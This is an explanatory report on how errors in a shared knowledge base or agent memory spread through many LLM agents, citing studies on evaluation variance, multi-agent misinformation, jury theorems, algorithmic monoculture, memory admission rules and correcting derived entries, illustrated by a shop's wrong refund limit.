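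With several runs per question, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a change. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues apply McNemar's test to whether the agent succeeded on every run of a task, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successful runs, which also detects partial improvements. When they gave a Kimi model clearer instructions, the number of tasks it always solved didn't rise significantly, but the number of successful runs per task did. The shop could also apply McNemar's test to stable wrong answers, by counting the questions that gain one and the questions that lose one when the knowledge base changes.

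### Why more runs can't replace more questions

An agent's score would come out differently with another set of questions, other wordings or another run. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates how much each of these contributes. For one agent at one temperature, with *N* questions, *V* styles of wording (such as formal, casual and misspelt) and *R* runs of each, a simplified version of the formula is

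*variance of the score = Q/N + W/V + I/(NV) + E/(NVR)*

*Q* measures how much questions differ in difficulty, *W* how much the styles differ overall, *I* how much the effect of a style depends on the question, and *E* how much repeated runs differ. Only the last term contains *R*, so extra runs don't change the other three.

The table applies this to the closed-book accuracy of 70% on the 30 questions with wrong entries. The calculation leaves out wording and uses assumed values of 0.15 for *Q* and 0.06 for *E*. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on all questions of that kind.

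| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to collect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 8.4 points |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 7.4 points |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.1 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 4.2 points |

Results on real tests are similar. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, a model passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs, so repeating the problems changed little. Even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. A knowledge base that makes results more consistent from run to run would presumably reduce the benefit further.

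Messing studied how to use a fixed number of answers on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Yang and colleagues also used. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and wording for less than 3%. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as asking new questions and then, once those ran out, rewording them. But when a model marked the answers on a safety test, the choice of judge alone contributed 44% of the variance, so adding judges helped more than adding questions. The shop can mostly avoid variance from judges by asking questions with short answers that software can check.

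*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that averaging over several runs can make a test much more sensitive. On 164 programming questions, the smallest gap that a typical paired comparison could detect fell from 8 points with one run to 2–4 points with many runs averaged. The results differ because Wang compared pairs of models. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so pairing removes most of the variation between questions and leaves mainly the variation between runs. Temperature also matters. On another programming test, variation between runs dominated at 0.8 and variation between questions dominated at 0.2, and Zhou and colleagues used 0.3.

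Extra runs would probably help the shop less than they helped Wang. The agent may adopt the planted error every time on one question and never on the next, so the difference between the corrected and planted versions can vary more across questions than the difference between two similar models. Pairing doesn't remove this variation, and only more questions can average it out.

Extra runs also can't make the questions more representative. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes between measuring performance on a fixed set of tasks and estimating it for a wider population. If the shop only cares about its 200 most common questions, enough runs will measure the agent's performance on them precisely. If it wants to know how the agent will do on next year's questions, uncertainty will remain however many runs it does, and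 a set with too few refund questions will give a misleading result every time.

Counting every run as an independent result is a common mistake. When Zhou and colleagues treated 99 problems with five runs each as 495 results, the confidence interval was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for those 99 problems alone. Resampling whole problems, with each problem's runs kept together, corrects the interval for new problems. Results from different models can also depend on each other if the models share the same random choices. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 45 runs by five models carried about as much information as 12 independent ones.

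Measuring agreement still requires some repetition. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from runs and how much from questions. The best number after that depends on cost:

*best number of runs = √[(run variance / question variance) × (cost of a question / cost of a run)]*

In their data, the ratio of the variances was about 0.28. If having the manager establish one answer costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per question is √(0.28 × 100), or about five. Checking the truth is usually the main expense in this design, so a handful of runs is reasonable, and any money left over should go towards more questions.

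### Which results support which claims?

The table assumes that the reference answers come from outside the knowledge base and that each difference is larger than chance would explain.

| Pattern of results | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Agreement is higher with the deployed knowledge base than without it, but accuracy isn't | The knowledge base makes answers more uniform without making them more accurate |
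| Accuracy rises overall but falls on questions with wrong entries | The knowledge base helps on balance, and the agent inherits some of its errors |
| Correcting the entries restores accuracy on those questions and changes little elsewhere | The wrong entries caused the loss |
| Irrelevant text changes the answers about as much as the deployed knowledge base does | The longer prompt may explain the change |
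| Agreement is equally high with corrected entries and planted errors, and the agent adopts most of the errors | Agreement says nothing about whether these entries are true |
| Agreement is clearly lower with planted errors | Repeating a question can expose some inherited errors |
| Accuracy is equally high with corrected entries and planted errors, and adoption is close to zero | The agent answers from memory, or checks entries against something else |
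| Agreement is high with fixed passages but low with live search | The search causes most of the variation |
| Adoption is high with fixed passages but low with live search | The search often misses the wrong entry, and the model doesn't resist it |
| The agent gives the same invented answer on every run when the entry is missing | The stable wrong answer comes from the model, not from the knowledge base |

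## What changes when many agents read the same source?

Suppose 1,000 customers each ask a separate copy of the shop's agent the same question, and each copy has a 2% chance of answering wrongly. On average, 20 customers get a wrong answer, whether the agents make separate mistakes or all copy one entry, but the mistakes are distributed very differently in the two cases.

If 1,000 agents each have a 2% chance of giving a wrong answer and their errors are independent, the number of wrong answers averages 20, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so it is nearly always between 10 and 35. If all the agents copy one entry that has a 2% chance of being wrong, the average is still 20, but either all of them are wrong or none are, and the standard deviation is 140.

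Most real groups of agents fall between these extremes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives a formula that covers them all. For *N* agents that each err with probability *p*, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors,

*variance of the number of wrong answers = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

The table applies *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) to the 1,000 agents. The last column shows how many independent agents would have an error rate that varies as much as that of the 1,000.

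| Correlation | Average wrong | Standard deviation | Chance that a second agent is wrong if the first is | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 | 2% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 15 | 3% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44 | 12% | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 | 100% | 1 |

Even a weak correlation between agents matters in a large group. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that a group with correlation ρ cannot be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent agents, so at a correlation of 0.1, a million agents would count as only about ten.

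As with repeated runs of one agent, this clustering doesn't show up in the error rate. It doesn't change the expected cost either, if every wrong refund costs the shop the same amount. Clustering matters when the shop can afford 20 wrong refunds but not 1,000, or when it relies on one agent to check another. Two agents that are each wrong 2% of the time would both be wrong 0.04% of the time if their errors were independent, but 2% of the time if they copy the same entry.

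### One misinformed agent or all of them

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested what happens when agents that work together share a mistake. They used three Qwen models and six workflows: working in a chain, voting, debating, reporting to a coordinator, revising work after feedback, and exchanging messages in a mesh. The questions came from HotpotQA. A language model altered a concrete detail in the supporting text, such as a name, date or quantity. Under common exposure, every agent that read the shared text got the altered version, while under localized exposure only one agent did.

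Averaged over the six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points under common exposure, depending on the model, and by about 2 to 4 points under localized exposure. Common exposure did more harm in every combination of model and workflow. The largest model was the most accurate in every workflow when the text was correct, but it lost 21 to 33 points.

The loss also depended on the workflow. With the oldest of the three models, accuracy under common exposure fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback workflow. All three models come from one family and these starting accuracies are low, so the exact losses may not carry over to stronger agents. The direction of the gap between the two kinds of exposure probably will carry over, because the gap is large.

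An agent can correct another agent's false claim only if it has something to compare the claim with. Under localized exposure, the other agents still have the true text, so the claim conflicts with what they have read. Under common exposure, their copies contain the same error, so checking the claim against the source makes it look more certain.

Yu and colleagues describe this with a model in which a change in an agent's input has two parts, one from the altered source and one from the altered messages of earlier agents. The agent then passes on some of that change. In a simplified version,

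*change in output = m × (change from the source + change from earlier messages)*

where *m* is the share the agent passes on. Suppose four agents work in a chain and *m* is 0.5. If only the first agent reads the altered source, the error halves at each step, and 6% of it reaches the final output. If all four read it, each one receives a fresh copy along with the previous agent's message. The share then rises from 50% after the first agent to 75%, 88% and finally 94%.

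The full model uses separate measurements of each agent's response. Its rankings of experimental conditions by how much the final output changed correlated with the measured rankings at 0.83 to 0.85. Predicting the final change directly from the change in the source achieved only 0.36 to 0.58. The prompt for the model that scored the changes included information about the planted error and an instruction to ignore it, which may have made the scores more orderly than they should be.

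*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when messages between agents were corrupted, a flat workflow kept a 53% success rate, while chains and hierarchies kept about 3%. It attributes the difference to a second path in the flat workflow that preserved the evidence. A second path doesn't help when the shared source itself is wrong, because every path then carries the same mistake.

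### Can the agents talk each other out of it?

Debate among agents can appear to remedy the error when only one agent has read the false entry. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a false passage to none, one, two or all of three honest agents. They compared each debate with a simple vote among three agents that had read the same mix of passages but never communicated.

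When one of three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote. The other two protected the group mainly by outnumbering the misinformed one. In debates among five agents, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer finished with the right one.

When all three agents had read the false passage, their accuracy after debate was 16 to 45 points lower than that of a single agent that hadn't read it. When most or all of the agents were misinformed, debate was still up to 24 points more accurate than voting. The questions concerned common sense, general knowledge and moral judgment, so the agents presumably knew some of the answers already and could remind each other of them, which agents relying only on the shop's policy page can't do.

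Becker and colleagues found that adding an agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy, but they tested this only with one misinformed agent. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable worked better, recovering up to 18 points of accuracy under voting when all three agents had read the passage. The experiments used the passages that two other models judged most misleading, so ordinary mistakes would probably do less damage.

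The most useful result for the shop may be that, on the common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three. A fourth agent that reads the same policy page adds little, but one that can consult the manager might correct the whole group.

### Juries that share their evidence

The case for consulting a group goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror has a better than one-half chance of being right, and the jurors' errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

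Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, showed why real juries don't fit Condorcet's model, in which the truth influences each juror directly. In their model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the jurors. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, all the jurors see the same hair, and adding more jurors won't make it less misleading.

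Dietrich and List define an ideal reading of the evidence as the verdict the best possible interpreter would reach from it without knowing the truth. They assume that the jurors' votes depend on the truth only through the evidence, that each juror has a better than even chance of matching the ideal reading, and that the jurors make independent mistakes in interpreting the evidence.

Let *q* be the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, *p* the probability that a juror matches the ideal reading, and *Mₙ* the probability that a majority of *n* jurors matches it. If *p* and *q* are the same in every case, then

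*P(majority is right) = q × Mₙ + (1 − q) × (1 − Mₙ)*

The second term covers juries that misread misleading evidence and so reach the right verdict by accident. As the jury grows, *Mₙ* approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches *q*. A larger jury therefore converges on the best reading of the evidence, but that reading is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

In the table, *q* is 90% and *p* is 70%, so a single juror is right 66% of the time. The middle column shows jurors who are also right 66% of the time but have independent evidence.

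| Number of jurors | Majority right, independent evidence | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 11 | 87% | 84% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 90% |

Small juries do almost equally well in both columns because most of their errors come from misreading. A shop with a long, confusing policy page would benefit from asking several agents and taking the majority answer. But if the page clearly gives the wrong number, "30 days", adding agents only makes that number more certain to be the majority answer.

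The limit also affects how confident anyone can be. Dietrich and List show that if the standard of proof is high enough, even an infinitely large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If 10% of the shop's pages are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the shop can't be 95% sure that a page is right, however many agents read it.

In earlier models of dependent jurors, dependence usually only slowed the approach to certainty. *Odds Law* explains when it prevents certainty altogether. If shared circumstances make every juror somewhat less reliable but never worse than chance, the majority of a large enough group is still right. But if they can make the whole group worse than chance, some errors will remain however large the group becomes. A wrong entry that most agents copy makes the group worse than chance on the questions it covers.

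Unlike these jurors, agents also bring what they learned in training. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on the whole network of causes behind people's opinions. For a public fact, that network includes each agent's training as well as the knowledge base, but for the shop's refund limit it includes little besides the page, so the shared-evidence model fits well.

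### When unanimity is a bad sign

A shared mistake can make a unanimous vote less trustworthy than a divided one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that this can happen when agents' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

Suppose ten agents review refund requests, half of which are valid. Each agent independently approves a valid request 90% of the time and otherwise rejects it because it misreads the date on the receipt. Among the invalid requests, 20% are for purchases made between 14 and 30 days ago. All ten agents approve these because the policy page wrongly gives the limit as 30 days instead of 14. Each agent has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving any other invalid request.

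The ten agents unanimously approve 35% of the valid requests and 20% of the invalid ones, so a unanimously approved request is valid only 64% of the time. They split nine to one in favor of 39% of the valid requests and almost none of the invalid ones, so a request with nine approvals is almost certainly valid. This is because the one dissenting vote suggests that the agents weren't all following the faulty rule.

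### Do different models provide independence?

Running the shop's agents on models from several companies doesn't prevent errors from the policy page if all the models copy it, and the models' other errors are also correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set and 42% on the other. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

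Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did models with the same design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. One possible reason is that accurate models miss only the hardest questions, which may each have one especially plausible wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could have the same effect, since good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

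These figures are compatible with the finding by Tan and colleagues that one model's stable errors rarely recur in another. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and gave the models few wrong answers to choose from. Tan and colleagues used open questions and included those that the second model answered correctly. A second model could often catch the first one's errors and still share too many of them for their votes to count as independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent judges, and that established methods of combining their votes couldn't make up the difference.

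### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem in hiring and lending. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is that they all fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse in normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than what each firm used before.

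In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use either its own evaluator, who ranks the candidates correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order otherwise, or an algorithm that ranks them correctly 88% of the time and in reverse order otherwise. The algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

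| | Chance | Value of the two people hired |
|---|---|---|
| Shared algorithm is right | 88% | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Shared algorithm is wrong | 12% | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Both evaluators are right | 64% | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Only one evaluator is right | 32% | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Both evaluators are wrong | 4% | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The average total is 10.8 with the algorithm and 10.96 with separate evaluators. When the algorithm is wrong, neither firm hires the best candidate. With separate evaluators, the second firm often hires the candidate the first one missed. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than with separate evaluators.

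The loss in this example is only about 1.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the worst possible loss in a related hiring model, also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That result depends on firms competing for the same people, which the shop's agents don't do. In both cases, a second decision can no longer make up for a mistake in the first.

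### When the same people fail everywhere

A small average loss can still be serious for particular people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. Their hypothesis was that systems which share components, such as training data, will fail the same people more often. They measured this with a ratio:

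*homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates*

The denominator is the share of cases that every system would fail if failures were independent, so a ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. If two of the shop's agents each have a 2% error rate and copy the same entries, the ratio is 0.02 / (0.02 × 0.02) = 50. With three agents it would be 2,500, so the ratio is useful only for comparing groups of the same size.

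Bommasani and colleagues first tested shared training data, using records of German loans and the US census. They trained models to make two or three different predictions about each person, such as whether the person had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from records of the same people or from records of different people in the same dataset. Error rates were nearly identical, but sharing records generally raised homogenization, though in some tests the models with separate records overlapped as much or more.

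The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups. An audit that compares only groups' error rates could therefore miss a person whom every system fails. The shop might similarly miss the pattern if it compared error rates by type of customer, when everyone who got a wrong answer had asked about refunds.

Sharing a large pretrained model doesn't always lead to shared failures. In tests with photographs, the failures of systems built on the same pretrained model overlapped less than those of systems trained from scratch, contrary to the prediction. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model's much broader data kept the systems from learning quirks of the small photo collection. In tests with text, failures overlapped most among systems that left the shared model unchanged, as predicted. A wrong entry in a shared knowledge base poses a more direct risk, because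 the agents copy its content instead of learning general patterns from it.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found similar overlap in errors outside the laboratory, in several commercial uses of machine learning. Improvements to individual models mostly didn't reduce the overlap, and it was only partly due to cases that people also find difficult.

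Kim and colleagues simulated the effect with language models that rated real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be due to error.

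Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that such exclusion is a good argument against monoculture. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept the argument about lost information, at least when the shared algorithm is no better than each of the separate ones. A single system that combined many different algorithms could avoid that loss, though they are unsure whether building one is practical.

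The reply about jobs doesn't apply to the shop's customers, because the number of correct answers isn't fixed. If agents relied on separately maintained sources, a customer who got the wrong refund limit from one agent could get the right limit from another without making anyone else worse off.

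## How does a wrong entry spread when agents write back to the store?

So far, the shop's agents have only read the policy page. Many agents also save what they learn, as notes or in a memory that other agents search later. Suppose one agent reads the mistaken "30 days", helps a customer return a lamp, and saves a note that lamps can come back "within a month". Another agent finds the page and the note and writes a summary of the returns rules, which also gives 30 days. The next agent finds the page, the note and the summary, which agree in different words even though the number in all three comes from the mistaken page.

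### How one source comes to look like three

An agent that treats these entries as separate evidence will be far too confident. Suppose the manager has also saved a note with the correct limit of 14 days, the two limits seemed equally likely beforehand, and any single source is right 80% of the time. Three independent sources for 30 days against one for 14 would give odds of (0.8/0.2)³ × (0.2/0.8), or 16 to 1, in favour of 30. But the agents' note and summary add no evidence beyond the page they came from, so there is only one source on each side and the odds are even.

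Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this a "false majority" in *Beyond Memory Majority*. It can reinforce itself, because an agent that accepts the majority's answer may save it as another entry. Similarity search also tends to retrieve entries that resemble each other and miss the one that contradicts them.

Their proposed remedy is to count underlying sources instead of entries. A trained model sorts the retrieved entries into groups that rest on the same evidence, and the strength of a group is that of its strongest member, so extra copies don't add to it. If *pⱼ* is group *j*'s share of the total strength, the effective number of sources is

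*N = (p₁^α + p₂^α + …)^(1/(1 − α))*

where α controls how much the larger groups count. In the example, the page and its two descendants form one group and the manager's note forms another. Each has a share of one half, so *N* is 2 although there are four entries. The calculation is easy once the groups are right, but finding the groups is hard when the copies have different wording.

A false note can also do harm when only its author reads it. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents that built towers of blocks kept notes in text files. One of the weakest builders had noted that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. The researchers suspect that this false belief held it back. Because different agents had recorded different false beliefs, the researchers suggest letting agents share their notes. Sharing should help if the other agents have tried placing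 blocks themselves, but not if they have only read the note and repeated it.

### A test with six agents and one memory

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to observe this process. Six agents work for six rounds. Some receive short documents about invented facts, and all can see the shared memory and propose claims to add to it. An admission rule decides which claims to accept, and every agent can read the accepted claims from the next round on. The software logs each write and each retrieval. Since the researchers wrote the documents, they know which ones are false and which are copies.

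In one scenario, an agent reads on a web page that the Croften county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its new head, and another agent reads that it has appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a different agent receives an official record confirming Kyle. At the end, a separate reader that has seen none of the documents answers a question using only the shared memory, or replies "unknown".

The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models, which served as both the agents and the reader. Three were small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B) and the fourth was Claude Opus 5.

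When the memory held one false claim and no true one to compete with it, the reader gave the false answer in 97–99% of tests, depending on the model (97% for Opus 5). The prompt described the memory as "vetted beliefs" and told the reader to use nothing else. Even a perfect reader would have had no reason to object, so the false answers weren't really a failure of reasoning. In all 1,551 tests where no claim had entered the memory, the readers replied "unknown" rather than inventing an answer.

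The reader was much less likely to give only the false answer when a true claim competed with it. In 160 tests with one false claim and one true one, the reader gave only the false answer 15% of the time and both answers another 29%. Opus 5, the stronger model, did better here, mentioning the false answer in 16% of its tests compared with 60% for Qwen. With three or more false claims beside a true one, the reader gave only the false answer in 42% of tests, but there were only 24 of these. All the tests with competing claims came from scenarios like the Croften one, where an official record supported the truth, so a true claim without that support might protect the reader less.

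### Can a rule keep false claims out?

The table compares five admission rules. The first four columns of figures show the share of false and true claims that each rule let into the memory. The last two show how often the reader gave the false answer, and how often it gave the true answer in scenarios that contained one.

| Rule | False admitted, Qwen | True admitted, Qwen | False admitted, Opus 5 | True admitted, Opus 5 | Reader wrong, Opus 5 | Reader right, Opus 5 |
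|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 44% | 73% |
| Majority vote of cited documents | 100% | 96% | 67% | 53% | 41% | 62% |
| A model judges each claim | 100% | 100% | 47% | 44% | 19% | 40% |
| Two sources, after merging near-duplicates | 31% | 13% | 25% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| Authoritative sources only | 16% | 48% | 12% | 35% | 6% | 60% |

The majority vote admits a claim if a document it cites supports it and nothing in view contradicts it. False claims usually passed because the false documents they came from supported them. With Llama's agents, the vote did refuse 89% of false claims, mostly because those claims cited nothing. Yet the reader was exposed to a false claim almost as often as with no rule, because one admitted copy is enough for exposure.

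The model judge sees the claim, the documents it cites and the current contents of the memory. As the judge, Qwen approved every claim. Opus 5 was much stricter, but it rejected true claims about as often as false ones. Like the model that checks automatically written test questions, the judge can check claims only against the documents.

Requiring two sources after merging near-duplicates kept out most false claims and even more of the true ones, presumably because agents often cited just one document for a claim, whether or not it was true. Merging duplicates when saving them, without requiring a second source, helped even less. The researchers tested this with Mem0, an existing memory system, which merged 86% of the admitted claims from Llama's agents. The memory still held a false claim in 60 of 100 scenarios, compared with 63 without Mem0, which had mostly merged false claims into other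 false claims already stored.

Accepting only authoritative sources gave the best balance, but the memory then lacks anything that no authority has published, and in one group of scenarios the reader never gave the right answer. The rule also relies entirely on the label. When a reworded copy of a false claim was labelled as coming from an official register, the reader repeated it in 70% of tests. The shop's policy page is as official as any document the shop has, so this rule would admit "30 days".

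Li and colleagues also separated whether a claim was true from how it was supported. They gave one agent a claim and either a verbatim copy, a reworded copy or an independent, officially labeled restatement. The table shows how often each rule stored the claim. "Perfect lineage" is the two-source rule plus a complete record of which document came from which. No real system would have such a record.

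| Rule | Verbatim copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent source: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources, after merging near-duplicates | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Authoritative sources only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Perfect lineage | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

Each model contributed only ten scenarios per cell, so small differences mean little, but the main pattern is clear. Merging near-duplicates fails once an agent rewords the copy, which language models do constantly. Tracking lineage solves that problem, but it doesn't show whether a claim is true, because two independent sources can both be wrong.

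Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, report better results for a rule that sends every claim with related sources to a person for review. On 120 candidate memories from their own project, 3% of the ones it stored were unsafe to store, compared with 44% when they stored everything. However, people had to review about half of the candidates. That test also included labels showing which observations shared a source. In the benchmark, the same rule had to infer this from the text, and it stored 78% of the false claims that came with a reworded copy. The difference is probably due mainly to the source labels.

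### Does writing back create more errors?

In the benchmark, agents writing back to the shared memory mostly added agreement with false claims that the documents had already introduced. This supports the idea of a self-reinforcing loop less than one might expect. Li and colleagues reran 60 scenarios with the agents unable to read the memory, though the reader still could. Every proposed claim was accepted. Opus 5's agents proposed 2.2 claims per scenario instead of 8.3, so most of what they had been writing followed from reading the memory. But the number of false claims stored fell only from 28 to 27, and the reader's rate of false answers fell only from 27% to 23%.

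This test couldn't show the loop at its most harmful. If a rule admits everything, extra agreement can't help a false claim get in, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with rules that count support. The test also ran for only six rounds, which is short compared with months of use in a real business.

The agents were also told to declare any shared claim they relied on, which would have been an easy way to trace where claims came from. Qwen's agents declared none for any of their 78 claims in the main scenarios. Across the whole study, none of the 1,695 false claims that entered the memory was corrected. This doesn't show that correction is impossible, because none of the rules could remove a claim.

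### Wrong messages that replace right answers

The benchmark's reader had only the shared memory. An agent with its own evidence should be harder to mislead, and Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much harder in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One model drafted an answer and sent it to a receiver, a second model that also had the documents or database description needed for the task. They used five sets of questions and five receivers, and looked at the questions that a receiver got right in at least two of three attempts without a message.

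In 297 of the 2,667 such cases (11.1%), the message turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of receiver and question set. These rates include cases where the message was correct, so the rate for wrong messages alone is higher. On a set of database queries, GPT-4o mini received wrong messages for 17 questions it could answer, and it abandoned its right answer on 11 of them.

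In 77 of the 82 reversals that Gong and colleagues examined (94%), the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer. The figure may differ for other tasks, because four of the five combinations they examined used the same set of questions. But the effect depended on what the message claimed. In all 11 combinations tested, when the researchers reversed the message's conclusion and kept the receiver's evidence the same, accuracy fell if the original conclusion had been right and rose if it had been wrong.

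Several obvious precautions failed. Labelling the message "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the receiver to prioritize its own evidence. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message didn't protect it either. When the two stronger models wrote out their reasoning, the receiver typically cited the relevant evidence but still gave the sender's wrong answer.

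Correct messages help with questions the receiver would otherwise get wrong, and removing them lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points, so refusing all messages isn't a solution. For receivers that had evidence, the benefits and harms of messages roughly cancelled out overall.

These were direct messages, but a saved note also reaches a later agent as text in its prompt. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, agents that still had the true text limited the damage from a misinformed one, but the reversals suggest that this protection is incomplete. An agent that has read the manager's correct "14 days" may still accept a colleague's "30 days" and save it.

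### Copied labels in protein databases

The best-measured case of errors spreading this way comes from public protein databases and is much older than language-model agents. These databases list the sequences of millions of proteins, with labels for what they do. Laboratories can test only a tiny fraction of the proteins, so software commonly finds a similar sequence that already has a label and copies the label across. The copied label can then be copied again to another sequence. Many of the proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. Enzymes with a common ancestor and similar sequences can drive different reactions, so a copied label may be wrong, and later copies repeat the mistake.

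In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked 7,255 labelled sequences against experimental findings on 37 enzyme families, which belong to six larger groups. In three databases that depend largely on automatic labelling, the average share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 63% across the six groups. In Swiss-Prot, where human curators check the labels, it was close to 0% for most families. But Swiss-Prot covers fewer sequences, because curators can't keep up with the flow of new ones.

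The three automated databases usually had nearly the same error rate. For one group of enzymes, the rates were 24%, 22% and 22%. Many of their sequences and labels were identical, so a biologist who checked a wrong label against another database would often have found the same mistake and taken it for confirmation.

In the largest archive studied, almost none of the relevant sequences deposited in 1993 had wrong labels, but about 40% of those deposited in 2005 did. One sequence was labelled "mandelate racemase" although its protein almost certainly catalyses a different reaction, and 11 very similar sequences had the same label. After an early error, similar sequences with the same wrong label were often deposited in later years. This looks like copying, but Schnoes and colleagues couldn't trace how the errors spread because the records don't show where each label came from. They also chose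 protein families that are especially easy to confuse, so the error rates don't apply to proteins in general.

When 111 of the wrong entries were later rechecked, 107 still had the same label, partly because the archive is meant to preserve what researchers submitted, and the labels belong to the submitters.

Such errors can last for decades. In *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) describe a mislabelling of several enzymes that began in the 1990s and still affected databases and published papers more than 20 years later. They also cite a 2017 count in which only about 7,000 of 214,000 enzyme labels in a major database rested on experiments. They think the overall damage to their field has probably been limited, partly because biologists run follow-up experiments before relying on a label, but they add that few people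 have tried to measure it. The shop has no similar check before it refunds a lamp.

### Why correcting the first entry leaves its copies

Suppose the manager changes the policy page to 14 days. The agents' note and summary still give the old limit, and they outnumber the page two to one. An agent that goes with the majority of entries will treat the corrected page as wrong.

To fix the copies, the shop needs a record of which source each claim came from. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that shares some authors with the benchmark, describes a similar case in which a false tool result enters a customer's profile. The profile still supports a wrong refund after someone has corrected the original. The paper's system records the source of each entry and, when a source turns out to be wrong, withdraws the entries derived from it. It can't recover a refund that an agent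 has already paid, and it doesn't repair entries whose origin nobody recorded.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) corrected sources in six existing memory systems and found that 76–90% of the affected items, such as summaries and saved procedures, remained available to agents. Software can withdraw every affected item if it has a complete lineage, which records what each item was derived from. But when the researchers deleted just 1% of the lineage links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% missing, 62% did. Small gaps have large effects because a missing link hides everything further down the chain. If an item is 19 steps from the original mistake and each link has a 1% chance of being lost, the chain has a 17% chance of being broken.

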